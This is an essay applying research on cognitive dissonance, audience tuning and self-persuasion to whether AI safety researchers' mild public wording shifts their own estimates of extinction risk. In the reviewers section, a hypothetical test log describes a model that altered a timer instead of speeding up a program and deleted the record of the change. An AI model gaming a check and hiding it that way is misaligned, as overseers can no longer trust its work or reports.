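In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free the students said they had felt, rather than by their assigned condition. Students who wrote in favour of the policy brought their attitudes into line with the essay only if they reported high freedom of choice. Pauer and colleagues concluded that perceived choice is crucial after all, and that the method used to manipulate it may have become outdated. Modern consent forms stress that taking part is voluntary, so even students who are told to write may feel they have a choice.

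In another commentary, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students in the imposed condition rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, which might have been enough for them to experience dissonance. In that case, the replication compared two groups who both felt fairly free.

Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier experiments had reported even higher ratings of freedom in their low-choice groups, and that the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. They also objected that the reanalysis is exploratory and correlational. Students with strong views on fees may feel less free when writing against those views and also be harder to persuade, without either causing the other. In the neutral group, students who felt freer changed less, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

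The experiment gives another reason to doubt that felt freedom caused the change. Reminding students that they could refuse raised their sense of freedom by about two points. If each additional point made people more likely to change their minds, the free-choice group should have changed more than the imposed group, and it did not. Defenders of choice could reply that freedom matters only above some threshold, which nearly everyone in both groups had already passed. But the reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues assumes a gradual relationship, so it doesn't support that reply.

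Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones offered other explanations, including the pandemic, overly long essays, and a filler task before the essay that might have made the issue seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues answered that if a short filler task can remove the effect, dissonance should be hard to find in ordinary life, where people are nearly always doing something beforehand. They accepted that their study did not disprove the whole theory. The study tested one widely used procedure, and others may give better evidence.

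A later preprint commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, uses non-laboratory evidence from studies of military conscription, longitudinal research on fraternity hazing, and archival work on religious groups whose prophecies failed. According to the commentary, people do not generally come to justify what they were forced to do or worked hard for. Hazing does not predict greater solidarity, and cults tend not to survive a failed prophecy.

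These cases last much longer than a five-minute essay, which makes them more like a career. The conscripts are weak evidence against the classic theory, though. A man who faces prison if he refuses to serve has an even better excuse than someone paid $20, so Festinger would not have expected him to change his mind about the army. Hazing is a better test, because students can usually walk away from a fraternity, but it involves suffering for a group rather than saying something false.

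### Does mild wording contradict the belief?

Our researcher's denial at lunch closely resembles the lie about the pegs, because she told a colleague the opposite of what she believed. If a reviewer asked her to add that failures of her method could cost money but could never endanger humanity, and she complied, she would again be stating something she rejects.

A translation creates no such conflict, because it states the same belief in other words.

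Researchers more commonly leave extinction out, and dissonance theory is harder to apply to that case. In the first step of their argument, Festinger and Carlsmith assume that someone who believes X would say so. This is reasonable when a person is asked about X directly, but nobody mentions every belief in every talk. The researcher presumably has many other beliefs that she leaves out of a robustness workshop talk without any distress.

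Extinction might be different, because she may feel that anyone who really gave it a 10% chance would bring it up whenever people were listening. Her silence then conflicts with her belief much as Paul's steak conflicts with his speeches, although neither has said anything false. So whether an omission creates dissonance depends on what she thinks her belief obliges her to do. A colleague with the same p(doom) who thinks technical talks should stick to technical results would feel no conflict.

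The neutral essay is the closest thing in the replication to a talk about stop signs. The students assigned to it opposed higher fees but spent five minutes writing about something else. They felt less conflicted than the other groups, and their attitudes changed less. They still became slightly more favourable to higher fees, but the study had no group that wrote nothing, so it can't show whether writing on another subject contributed to the shift. The result gives no evidence that leaving a belief unmentioned affects it the way contradicting it does.

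Cognitive dissonance therefore applies best to what researchers may say in conversation, in job interviews or in answers to hostile questions, where someone can ask them directly what they believe. Published papers show very little of these exchanges.

### "I say this so that the work gets published"

In the classic theory, a strategic reason counts toward C, the cognitions consonant with what a person said. A researcher who plays down her worries to get a paper accepted can explain her words by that goal, much as the well-paid students could explain theirs by the $20. This holds even though she chose the strategy herself, since the students were also free to turn the money down, and three men did refuse to be hired.

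The theory then predicts that she is more likely to change her belief by denying it casually than by denying it for a large reward. A denial in a grant application worth two years' salary should barely affect her belief, because the money gives her a strong reason to make it. The laugh at lunch should affect it more, because she denied her belief only to avoid an awkward minute.

A researcher's reason for hiding her view also matters. Suppose she avoids mentioning extinction because she thinks milder language will bring more people into safety research, as Hendrycks hoped it would. That is a good reason for her only while she believes the danger is serious. If she lowered her p(doom) to 0.1% to relieve her discomfort, she would lose much of her justification for having hidden her view, so she has a motive to keep believing in the danger. A researcher who only wants to publish has no such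 motive, because the paper helps her career equally whether her p(doom) is 0.1% or 10%.

The replication gives some reason to doubt this protection, because students with an excuse changed their views as much as students without one. But their excuse was a brief instruction from an experimenter, and many of them still felt moderately free to refuse. Vaidis and Sleegers did not vary payment or give anyone a long-term purpose. A strategy that she has thought through and discussed with colleagues may be a much stronger justification than the experimenter's instruction.

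Even if having an excuse doesn't protect a researcher's beliefs, it doesn't follow that every mild description puts them at risk. In the replication, students' attitudes moved when they argued for a policy they opposed. A researcher does something similar when she writes three paragraphs on why extinction is improbable, whatever her reason, but not when she explains why a classifier misreads stop signs, because that takes no position on extinction. On this evidence, what she argues for affects her belief more than whether she has a good excuse for arguing it.

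### Other ways to relieve the discomfort

Even if she does feel dissonance, she can relieve it without changing her p(doom). She can decide that wording is unimportant and that "robustness" is just a label reviewers like. Psychologists call this trivialisation, and Vaidis and Sleegers cite experiments on it and on denying responsibility, which in her case might mean blaming the reviewers. She might also come to believe that talk of extinction puts people off and does more harm than good, which would change her opinion about communication but not her estimate of the danger.

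People can also reduce the dissonance by exaggerating the value of what the false statement achieved. Festinger and Carlsmith looked for this by asking the men how scientifically important the experiment was. The $1 group rated it somewhat higher than the $20 group, though the difference was not significant at the usual level. A researcher could similarly persuade herself that a minor workshop paper was vital to the field.

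A researcher can also correct herself later, in conversation or by mentioning extinction in her next talk. One of the men whom Festinger and Carlsmith excluded from the $1 group tried to do something similar. He asked the young woman for her phone number so that he could call and explain, and wanted to wait until she had finished. The remaining participants had no natural opportunity before the interview to take back what they had said.

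Dissonance theory does not specify which of these she will choose. Her p(doom) might be the easiest to change, because it is uncertain and nobody can check it, or among the hardest, if she chose her job because of it and most of her friends share it. Sleegers and colleagues warn that so many possible routes, often unmeasured, could make the theory unfalsifiable. A supporter can attribute a fall in her p(doom) after years of denials to dissonance, but if it stays at 10%, the supporter can say that she trivialised the wording instead. To count against the theory, a study would also have to measure, before and after the denials, how much she thinks the wording matters.

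## The saying-is-believing effect: adjusting a message to its audience

The students who argued for higher fees knowingly wrote the opposite of what they thought. At work, people more often say things they do believe, but choose the ones that will suit the listener. A teacher who knows that a colleague is fond of a pupil will probably mention the pupil's jokes before his late homework. Psychologists call this audience tuning. Speakers who do it may later remember the subject as they described it, which is called the saying-is-believing effect.

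The saying-is-believing effect fits the case of a researcher who calls her work "robustness" better than dissonance does, because she doesn't have to say anything false. The listener's opinion also matters in this effect, whereas the two earlier theories treat listeners mainly as a source of pressure.

### Describing Michael

Higgins and Rholes published the best-known early experiment in 1978. Most later ones follow their procedure, which Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) describe in *Shared Reality*:

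1. A student reads a short essay about another student, whom one version calls Michael. Each passage fits a flattering trait and an unflattering one about equally well. For example, Michael sees few people outside business and "feels he doesn't really need to rely on anyone", so he could be independent or aloof.
2. The experimenter mentions, as if in passing, that the person who will receive her message likes Michael, or dislikes him.
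3. She describes Michael without naming him, so that the recipient, who knows him, can pick him out from several people.
4. After a delay, usually of at least ten minutes, she writes down the original essay as accurately as she can.
5. Two coders rate how favourable her message and her recall are.

After reading an essay about a man named Michael, people describe him more favorably to someone who likes him. Their later recall of the essay is biased in the same direction, even though they are asked only for what it said. In a 1978 study, this bias appeared even among people who first tried to recall the essay two weeks later, according to Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*.

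Higgins and Rholes had other participants learn the recipient's attitude, read the essay and expect to write a message that they never got to write. Their recall was not biased toward the recipient's attitude. A recipient's dislike of Michael is some evidence that he is unpleasant, but these participants had the same evidence as those who wrote, so the writing seems to have made the difference. The hypothesis about AI researchers needs the same kind of comparison, between people who have the same evidence and differ only in whether they speak.

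### From rehearsal to shared reality

Higgins and Rholes first explained the effect through memory. Writing the message creates a second, slanted memory of Michael, and because the original fades faster, the writer relies more and more on the slanted one.

The 2005 experiments made that explanation look incomplete. After sending their message, some speakers learned that the recipient had correctly identified the target, while others learned that the recipient had picked the wrong person. Speakers' recall shifted towards the recipient's attitude only after a success. Both groups had written their messages under the same conditions, so the writing could not explain the difference.

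Echterhoff and colleagues concluded that speakers adopt their own slanted description when they feel that they and the listener see the same thing. This is what they mean by a shared reality. The 2009 paper gives it four conditions, which the teacher and her colleague can illustrate:

- They have an inner state in common, such as the belief that the pupil is gifted. Nodding at the same moment is not enough.
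- The state is about the same thing. If both merely feel cheerful, they share a mood.
- The right motive produced the agreement. The teacher wants to understand the pupil (an epistemic motive) or to feel close to her colleague (a relational motive). Wanting a favour from the colleague would not count.
- The teacher feels that they have connected. She can be wrong about this, because the colleague may privately think the pupil is a nuisance.

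The feedback result is hard to reconcile with dissonance theory. A speaker who slants her description and then learns that it misled the recipient has, if anything, more reason to feel uncomfortable, yet her memory shifts less. The result is also hard to reconcile with self-perception theory, because speakers in both groups behaved the same way under the same pressure and so should have inferred the same thing from their behaviour.

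A simpler explanation is that when a recipient who knows Michael can't recognise him from the description, the speaker reasonably infers that the description was probably poor and stops relying on it. This wouldn't require any feeling of connection with the recipient. Echterhoff and colleagues favour their own account partly because speakers' trust in the recipient's judgement of other people statistically accounted for the differences in recall, but that trust could equally come from the speaker's inference about the description.

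### Tuning for a reward

Echterhoff, Higgins, Kopietz and Groll tested the third condition, the motive, in experiments published in 2008. Each experiment compared the standard task with a version that gave speakers another reason to tailor their message to the recipient. In one version, the researchers offered speakers money for a message that matched the recipient's attitude. In another, they asked speakers to entertain the recipient with an exaggerated caricature of the target. In a third, the experimenter bluntly told speakers to adapt the description to the recipient's attitude.

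In another experiment, German students wrote to either a German or a Turkish recipient. The researchers assumed that students would adjust their message to suit the Turkish recipient mainly to be polite and seem unprejudiced. The table shows the pattern as Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine report it, along with a related 2009 experiment in which students described an employee to someone in the same company.

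| Situation | Did the message suit the recipient? | Did later recall lean the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard task | Yes | Yes |
| Payment for a matching message | Yes, more than in the standard task | No |
| Entertaining caricature | Yes, more than in the standard task | No |
| Blunt instruction to adapt | Yes | No |
| Turkish recipient, German speaker | Yes, as much as for a German recipient | No |
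| Company board member as recipient | Yes | No |
| Student temp as recipient | Yes | Yes |

The speakers who slanted their messages most, to earn money or to amuse, were among those whose memories of the essay did not shift toward what they had said. The evidence suggests that this was not because they remembered the original essay better. They reproduced, if anything, fewer accurate details from it, and they were no better at telling which statements had come from the essay and which from their own message.

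Money also kept the men who received $20 for praising the peg task from believing their own praise, but for a different reason. In dissonance theory, the payment justifies the lie, while in shared-reality theory it gives the speaker a purpose other than finding out what Michael is like. Echterhoff and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by asking speakers how much outside demands had shaped their message. If dissonance caused the bias, the speakers who felt the most pressure should have shown the least bias. The correlations were close to zero, between −0.11 and 0.06.

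That finding is also a slight problem for the shared-reality account. If tuning a message under outside demands fails to create a shared reality, people who felt such demands should have shown less bias. Bias did rise with trust in the recipient's view, whereas dissonance theory would predict the opposite. That trust was higher in the standard task than among speakers trying to earn money or get laughs.

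The politeness result is also less direct than the one about money, because nobody instructed the German students to be polite. Echterhoff and colleagues inferred that motive from the students' lower trust and from their more frequent reports of making an active effort to suit a Turkish recipient.

An earlier experiment by Todorov (2002) conflicts with the result for blunt instructions. He gave some speakers a very obvious instruction to tailor their descriptions to the recipient, and found that their impressions of the target were unaffected but their memories were still biased. If he is right, speakers who know they are slanting a description may keep their original opinion but still remember the target inaccurately. A p(doom) is an opinion, so a researcher who deliberately adjusts her message might keep hers unchanged, at least until she starts reasoning from what she remembers.

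### Experts, outsiders and groups

The board member in the table knew far more about assessing employees than the student temp did but had no effect on the speakers' memories, so expertise alone was evidently not enough. The speakers trusted the temp more and were more willing to be close to him or her.

Adjusting a message to an outsider can bias memory, however. Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins (2017), in *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, again had Germans write to Turkish recipients. The memory bias appeared when the person they described was also Turkish, which made the recipient seem a better judge of him. It also appeared when the audience was three Turks who all held the same opinion of him.

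Agreement within an audience can bias a speaker's recall even without a message. In an experiment by Higgins, Echterhoff and colleagues (2007), speakers who expected to write to one person showed the bias only if they actually wrote. Those who expected to write to three people who agreed with one another showed it even if they wrote nothing. Speakers also trusted the group more than the individual. If AI researchers agree with one another, that agreement might strongly influence what each of them believes. But if their beliefs would shift just from knowing what their colleagues think, their own vocabulary isn't the cause. They would be treating the agreement as evidence, and the hypothesis is about the effect of vocabulary when the evidence stays the same.

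Whether several people count as a group depends on how the speaker sees them. Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, asked 57 Japanese students to email a description of a laptop to six people who had already rated it. Some students read that the six came from the same place, had similar hobbies and discussed the laptops actively, while others read that they had little in common. Students adjusted their message to the audience when they saw it as a unit and trusted its judgement, and their own impression of the laptop then moved towards the audience's. With about 14 students in each condition, the study provides only weak support for a result that depends on several factors at once, but it does suggest that the effect is not limited to judgements of people.

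### Writing to two audiences who disagree

All of this concerns speakers with one audience or one united group, but safety researchers often have two audiences. *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences* (Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins, 2022) studied speakers with two audiences, using 151 students at Columbia University after excluding 36 others who had become suspicious or did not believe the audiences were real.

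Each student read an essay about James, who had supposedly spent a month in a chat room with other students. The essay mixed ambiguous passages with equal numbers of clearly positive and clearly negative ones. The student then wrote two descriptions of James, in random order, one for a chat-room member who liked him and one for a member who disliked him. About ten minutes later, she learned that one member had recognised James from her description and the other had not. She then tried to recall the essay. Coders rated the descriptions and the recalled essays on a scale from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

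| Average rating | Recipient who liked James | Recipient who disliked James |
|---|---|---|
| Description, if written first | +1.62 | −0.41 |
| Description, if written second | +1.74 | −0.97 |
| Recall, when this recipient had recognised him | +0.66 | −0.01 |

The students tailored their messages to both recipients, and their recall then depended on which of the two had apparently understood them. The order in which they wrote the messages made no significant difference. The gap in recall was 0.67 points, a moderate effect size (d) of roughly 0.43, calculated from the averages and standard deviations. It was smaller than the slant in the messages.

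The effect also seems lopsided. After success with the hostile recipient, recall scored almost exactly zero, about what an accurate memory of a balanced essay might produce. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so the whole effect could come from the recipient who liked James. Pinelli and colleagues note that people have been readier to share a view with someone who likes the target.

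Two further results complicate the explanation. The slant of a student's message did not account for the slant of her recall, so it isn't clear that the saying produced the believing. She may have just sided with whoever had understood her. And when 109 of the students repeated the recall test online a week later, the feedback no longer had any detectable effect. That is fewer than the 142 people Pinelli and colleagues had calculated they needed, so a small effect might have survived unnoticed, but it fits poorly with the two-week result from 1978. (How long such shifts last matters a great deal for a career, and has its own evidence.)

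McCann, Higgins and Fondacaro ran a two-audience experiment in 1991 that measured attitudes to the target instead of memory. A week after writing to both audiences, speakers' attitudes leaned towards the view of the audience they had addressed last. In 2020, Mata and Semin tested memory after each message and found no advantage for the first or the last audience. If recency matters, a researcher's views might depend on whether she has just come back from a machine-learning conference or a safety workshop.

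### How solid is the effect?

Several laboratories in different countries have found the effect. In Yin and Liu's *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect* (2025), for example, 70 students in Tianjin described one person by typing and another face to face. The listener's attitude changed both their descriptions and what they recalled about the two people. By the study's own measure, that attitude accounted for 89% of the relevant variation in recall, compared with 5% for the feedback in Pinelli and colleagues' experiment. The two comparisons differ, but 89% is extraordinarily high for social psychology, which is a reason to be cautious about the result.

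In the Tianjin study, the listener was an assistant who could smile or gesture in the face-to-face version. Every participant then heard that the listener had succeeded, so the study could not compare success with failure. Typing produced more slanted recall than talking when the listener disliked the target, and less when the listener liked him, so the results don't support a simple rule about whether papers or conversations have more influence.

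Echterhoff and colleagues pooled their own experiments in 2008 and found that trust in the audience was strongly associated with biased recall, while rehearsal and the ability to tell the essay from the message were not. Their 2017 paper includes another such analysis. Neither analysis covers failed attempts by other researchers. The dissonance replication by Vaidis and Sleegers shows how much a large preregistered test can change the conclusions about an effect. The saying-is-believing effect deserves a similar test that includes the payment and feedback conditions.

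### Reviewers and the safety community

Suppose our researcher submits a paper on AI systems that misread stop signs. She tailors it to the reviewers' tastes, and they like it. The second condition fails because the view she shares with the reviewers is about stop signs rather than catastrophic risk from AI, so the theory gives little reason to expect her p(doom) to change.

A different paper would carry more risk. Suppose she has studied the log of a test in which a model, asked to make a program run faster, altered the timer instead and then deleted the record of the change. Like Michael's behaviour, this could be the result of a badly specified objective, or the model may have been deceiving its testers. For reviewers who dismiss talk of deception, she describes a badly specified objective and gives the deleted record half a sentence. If the effect carries over, she will later remember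 the log as less suggestive of deception than it was. Her p(doom) rests partly on her memory of such episodes, so it could fall without new evidence.

Whether this happens should depend on why she suited the reviewers:

- If she thinks they are probably better judges of such logs than she is, or wants to see the matter as they do, she resembles the speakers in the standard task. Her memory should move.
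- If she only wants the paper accepted, she resembles the speakers who wrote for money. She may play down the deception even more than a colleague who respects the reviewers, and still remember the log correctly.

Hendrycks deliberately chose a milder tone for academic readers, so he seems closer to the second case. Mainstream vocabulary may therefore have the least effect on the beliefs of people who use it most strategically, and more effect on sincere newcomers who admire the field and want to belong to it.

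The experiments gave each speaker one prominent goal, but real motives are usually mixed. A researcher can want her paper accepted and also respect its reviewers. She may also trust them about classifiers but think they have never seriously considered extinction. The 2017 experiments suggest that trust depends on the topic, since Germans adopted a Turkish recipient's view when the target was also Turkish. The board member's lack of influence suggests that a close colleague of her own rank could affect her more than a distinguished reviewer she has never met.

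Having a paper accepted resembles the success feedback in the experiments, because it comes after the message and signals that the audience approved. But the recipient in the experiments knew Michael independently and recognised him, whereas reviewers have usually seen only what the researcher chose to tell them about the log. Their approval therefore doesn't confirm that her description fits. A reviewer who wrote "we see exactly this in our own models" would come much closer to confirming it. Acceptance is also partly a reward, since she wanted it.

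The decision also tends to arrive as a form letter. In *Adjusting shared reality* (2013), Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins studied speakers who had written to an outsider and then heard from the experimenter that they had succeeded. This impersonal feedback produced no memory bias. If she regards mainstream reviewers as outsiders, an acceptance forwarded by a conference chair might have just as little effect, and a friendly conversation at her poster might have more.

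Now suppose she also describes the log on a safety forum, where she dwells on the deleted record. Self-perception theory couldn't predict which of her two descriptions she would draw on, but shared-reality theory predicts that she should lean towards the one she wrote for the audience she trusts and feels has understood her. For someone with friends in the safety community, that audience is probably the forum, which would keep her p(doom) up or push it higher. Someone who has moved to a university department, likes her new colleagues and finds the forum tiresome should drift the other way. So one author's p(doom) could rise and another's could fall even when they write the same mainstream paper.

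Affection may matter even where nobody claims expertise. The forum post *Shared reality: a key driver of human behavior* describes its author talking to his parents about AI and swinging between frustration and agreeing that "this whole thing is probably overblown". He attributes this to wanting to connect with them. This is one person's account of a mood during a conversation, and he doesn't say whether the agreement lasted. But it fits experiments by Sinclair, Hardin and colleagues, in which people's views on stereotypes moved further towards a partner's when they wanted a good relationship with that partner.

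### From a stranger's character to the probability of extinction

The people in these experiments had no opinion of Michael when they learned what the recipient thought. Our researcher may have held her view for years, has arguments for it, and has probably heard most of the reviewers' objections. Researchers at Münster, in the project *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, expect the bias to be smaller when people are confident in their own earlier judgement. If so, the experiments apply better to a student forming a first opinion about AI risk than to an established safety researcher.

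Uncertainty makes the effect more likely. Kopietz and colleagues gave speakers made-up feedback on how well they judged other people, and only those told they were bad at it later showed the memory bias. Hardly anyone can claim a good record of judging the probability of extinction, so even an expert might be open to influence on that number while staying firm about her own experiments.

No one has shown that giving a slanted description can shift the speaker's own probability estimate. The nearest classic result is Sherif's from the 1930s, in which people in a dark room judged how far a stationary light moved. Different groups settled on quite different answers, and members kept to their group's answer when they later judged alone. They could not check the movement, just as researchers cannot check a p(doom). But they had heard one another's estimates, so the result is evidence of learning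 from a group and only weak evidence about the effect of one's own wording.

There is also no way to convert Pinelli and colleagues' 0.67 points of favourability into percentage points of risk. It could correspond to a fall from 10% to 9%, or to no fall at all if she takes her number from a written forecast rather than from memory. Asking her whether her view has shifted would not settle the matter. Wagner and Echterhoff argued in a 2024 conference talk that these memory biases can arise without intention or awareness, so she could honestly report that she had changed only her words. A better test would be for her to write down what she remembers of the log and then reread it.

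## Self-persuasion: coming to believe the case one argues

A barrister who spends an evening looking for reasons to acquit her client will go to bed knowing more reasons to acquit him than to convict him. If she then wonders whether he did it, those are the reasons that come to mind. Self-persuasion means being convinced by arguments one has produced oneself, and it could work like this:

1. A person has to make a case for X.
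2. She looks for arguments for X and makes less effort to find arguments against it.
3. Later, when she considers whether X is true, she draws on the arguments she remembers.
4. She doesn't allow for having collected mostly one kind.

A barrister could come to believe her case while rehearsing it in an empty room. She need not feel discomfort, as she would in dissonance theory, or infer her opinion from her behaviour, as she would in Bem's theory. She also doesn't need an audience whose judgement she trusts.

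In the classic experiments, from 1954 and 1956, Irving Janis and Bert King had people improvise speeches for views they disagreed with. According to Festinger and Carlsmith, the speakers' private opinions moved towards the views they argued for, and moved further than those of people who only listened to a speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought this was because improvising makes people search for new arguments and rehearse them. Someone reading from a script says the same things in public but doesn't have to think of any reasons.

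Self-persuasion would explain why, in the replication by Vaidis and Sleegers, students who had to write an essay changed their views as much as students who were free to refuse. It fits the original peg experiment less well, because the men who received $20 also had to praise the tasks but did not come to like them. However, they spoke only briefly and may have had few arguments to make in favour of turning pegs.

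### Debaters who argue a randomly assigned side

Outside the laboratory, people mostly argue for what they already believe, so it's hard to tell whether arguing changed their minds. Competitive debating avoids this problem because organisers assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports experiments at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The 473 debaters, from 58 countries, completed 4,854 surveys covering 19 motions.

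In each round, debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without doing any research, and then debated for about an hour. They answered questions just before and just after the debate. One motion expressed regret that the EU had introduced freedom of movement, and its questions included the following:

- Factual belief: how likely is it that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country?
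- Confidence: how likely is it that the side proposing the motion will win at least half of the debates in other rooms?
- Attitude: how should the researchers divide a donation between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement?

The confidence question excluded the debater's own room so that her opinion of her skill would not affect her answer. She could win money for accurate answers to the first two questions.

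Before debaters learned the motions, future proposers and opponents gave the same average answers to factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides' answers had diverged.

| Measure | Gap between the two sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the proposing side (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the proposing side (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | 7.9 points (online only) |
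| Donation that favours the proposing side (nine steps) | 0.1 of a step, within the range of chance | 0.2 of a step |

Before the debate, the gaps in factual belief and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was 0.18 standard deviations, or 21% of the average effect in seven earlier studies, most of them in laboratories. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier effects may have been larger because journals favoured large effects and laboratory researchers picked topics on which people easily persuade themselves. They knew of only one exact replication of any of those studies, and it found about half the original effect.

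The debate did little to bring the sides' views back together. Afterwards, debaters could list more arguments for the opposing side, an average of 3.5 compared with 2.8, so they had evidently been listening. But the gap in factual belief did not shrink significantly, and the gap in confidence, which was 6.9 points among online debaters at the start, grew slightly if anything. Over the same hour, the difference in factual beliefs between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters fell from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues think this is because debaters kept defending their assigned side, and many of them were arguing against their own politics. At the online competitions, a gap of about four points in factual belief remained on the second day.

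Larger payments for accuracy didn't clearly help either. At the online competitions, where the prize for a question was either €5 or €50, the gap in factual belief was no smaller with the larger prize. The gap in confidence fell from about nine points to five, but that could have been chance. The test was fairly weak, because even on a €50 question the bias cost a debater only about €2 in expected winnings.

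Debaters with more than the median years of experience had a gap of about four points in factual belief, compared with ten for the others, but the two groups had almost the same gap in confidence. Our researcher's p(doom) is probably more like the confidence question, since she also has to judge the overall strength of a case and can't look up the answer. If so, being practised at argument may not protect her much.

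Knowing about the bias may not protect a researcher from it. The adjudicators, most of whom were experienced debaters, predicted that debaters would drift towards their assigned side, and overestimated how far the debaters' factual beliefs would move.

### How much do the arguments explain?

Before the debate, debaters had thought of nearly one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated how much of each gap this imbalance accounted for:

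- 14% of the gap in factual belief
- 44% of the gap in confidence
- 58% of the gap in donations

The 58% means little, because the gap in donations could have been due to chance. The estimate for factual belief was also too imprecise to rule out zero. So the evidence for one-sided search comes mainly from the confidence question.

Even that estimate assumes that nothing else affects both the arguments a debater lists and what she believes, which Schwardmann and colleagues call a fairly strong assumption in their online appendix. A debater who sympathised with her side, for example, might find arguments for it more easily and also be more confident in it. Within each side, the share of arguments a debater listed for the motion was also almost unrelated to her factual beliefs (a correlation of 0.06). Something other than the number of arguments must have moved those beliefs, perhaps the wish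 to win or the quality of one particular argument.

### Advocates in court

Practising lawyers also overrate their own side, but they choose their clients and areas of law, so those who represent employers may already have favoured them. To avoid this selection problem, Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, studied moot-court competitions, in which students argue invented appeals, at four American law schools over two years. After the competitions, students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had represented. According to Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, the assignment of sides was effectively random at three of the four schools, and the median student had worked on the case for more than 30 hours.

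Spamann found that much less time was enough. He put 391 law students into groups of three, with a lawyer for each side and a judge, to act out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Most had no more than half an hour with the materials before a ten-minute argument. Afterwards, 50% of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. The gap was about the same among students who had received their roles five days earlier.

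In two semesters, Spamann reminded half the students that they had been acting as advocates and that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Too few students saw the reminder to rule out a moderate benefit. In an earlier experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Spamann cites, people negotiating a settlement lost the bias after writing down the weaknesses of their own case.

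It's unclear whether believing their own case makes people better advocates. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side scored slightly higher, though the evidence was weak. In Eigen and Listokin's study, legal writing instructors rated their overconfident students' performance lower.

In all these experiments, the advocates had at least begun to prepare a case before anyone measured their beliefs. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020), in *The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices*, report ten experiments, with 3,104 participants in total, which suggest that advocacy may change beliefs even without this preparation. In one, people read about Harrison, an executive on trial for embezzlement, and learned whether he was really guilty. They then played a game as his defender or prosecutor. The defender's only task was to press the space bar whenever the word "GUILTY"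 appeared under Harrison's photograph. Defenders thought that good deeds reflected Harrison's true self better than bad deeds did, while prosecutors thought the reverse.

In another experiment, professional lawyers imagined working either for a man accused of publishing trade secrets or for the company suing him. They wrote about what they would find fulfilling in the job and then judged his character, without arguing for either side. Those who imagined working for him again thought his good deeds reflected his character better than his bad ones did, and those who imagined working for the company tended toward the opposite view.

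Melnikoff and Strohminger conclude that an incentive to advocate biases beliefs automatically. If they are right, one-sided search is only part of the explanation. But the lawyers had also written about how they would help their side win, and may have started thinking of arguments as they wrote. In a third experiment, participants judged a stranger before making a campaign advertisement for or against him. Depending on their role, they stood to gain $5 if he won or if he lost, so the money may have led them to like or dislike him.

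### What a robustness introduction argues for

Suppose our researcher writes this introduction to a paper:

> Image classifiers misread stop signs when snow or stickers cover part of them. Self-driving cars already rely on such classifiers. We show that a simple change in training prevents half of these errors.

She is arguing that the errors happen, that they matter now and that people can reduce them. If she persuades herself, she should come to believe these claims more firmly, but none of them is a reason to think that AI won't cause extinction. In a debate, her motion would be something like "robustness deserves more work", and her opponents might well be people who think AI systems are already safe enough.

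Arguing for this motion could still affect her p(doom) indirectly, in either direction. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that someone builds a system that would cause extinction unless researchers solve its robustness problems first, and a 50% chance that they fail to solve them, so her p(doom) is 10%. If years of writing about promising methods lower her second estimate to 45%, her p(doom) falls to 9%. But she has also spent those years arguing that models fail in ways their designers don't expect. If that raises her first estimate to 23%, her p(doom) becomes about 10.4%. We can't predict from self-persuasion alone which effect will be larger, but we have more reason to expect a fall in someone who mostly writes about how well her methods work than in someone who mostly documents models' failures.

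### Lower belief or lower attention

Writing introductions like this could simply make her think about extinction less often. Her attention to the subject is how often it crosses her mind and how easily she can recall arguments about it. That can fall while her belief, the probability she would give if asked, stays the same. A homeowner in San Francisco who spends a year renovating her kitchen may hardly think about earthquakes, yet still consider one as likely as she did before.

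Thinking about risk less often matters even if a researcher's p(doom) stays the same. She may still say 10% but choose her next project for its chances of publication, which her colleagues could easily mistake for a change of belief.

Thinking less about extinction might also lower a researcher's p(doom), if she estimates it from whatever arguments come to mind. The debating experiments give only limited support for this. Debaters thought up arguments for one side of a question and later gave their own views on it, whereas someone who writes about stop signs for five years neglects both sides of the argument about extinction. She may forget the sceptics' best objections as well as the reasons for worry. Her p(doom) might then vary more from day to day without being lower on average.

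Extinction may be an exception, because people may find it implausible until they hear an argument for it. If a researcher would put the probability at 1% without any arguments, and certain arguments once raised her estimate to 10%, forgetting the arguments on both sides would bring it back towards 1%. The debating study can't test this, because the organisers chose motions with reasonable arguments on each side. None of the experiments with lawyers measured what happens to a person's belief when they spend years arguing about something else.

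### Denying an interest in extinction

Now suppose a reviewer complains that her paper seems to be inspired by science fiction. Authors often answer reviewers in a rebuttal letter, and she writes:

> We have no interest in extinction scenarios. Companies test their systems before release, they lose money when a product is dangerous, and operators can shut down a system that misbehaves.

Her opening sentence misstates her motives but gives no reason to think extinction unlikely. If she had stopped there, she might have felt some dissonance, but she would have had no argument to persuade her. The three reasons that follow are arguments against her own belief, and she had to look for them. She would also have to look for such arguments if she spent ten minutes of a talk explaining why people should stop worrying about extinction. Janis and King's results suggest that the letter would affect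 her less if she had copied the paragraph from a co-author's earlier rebuttal.

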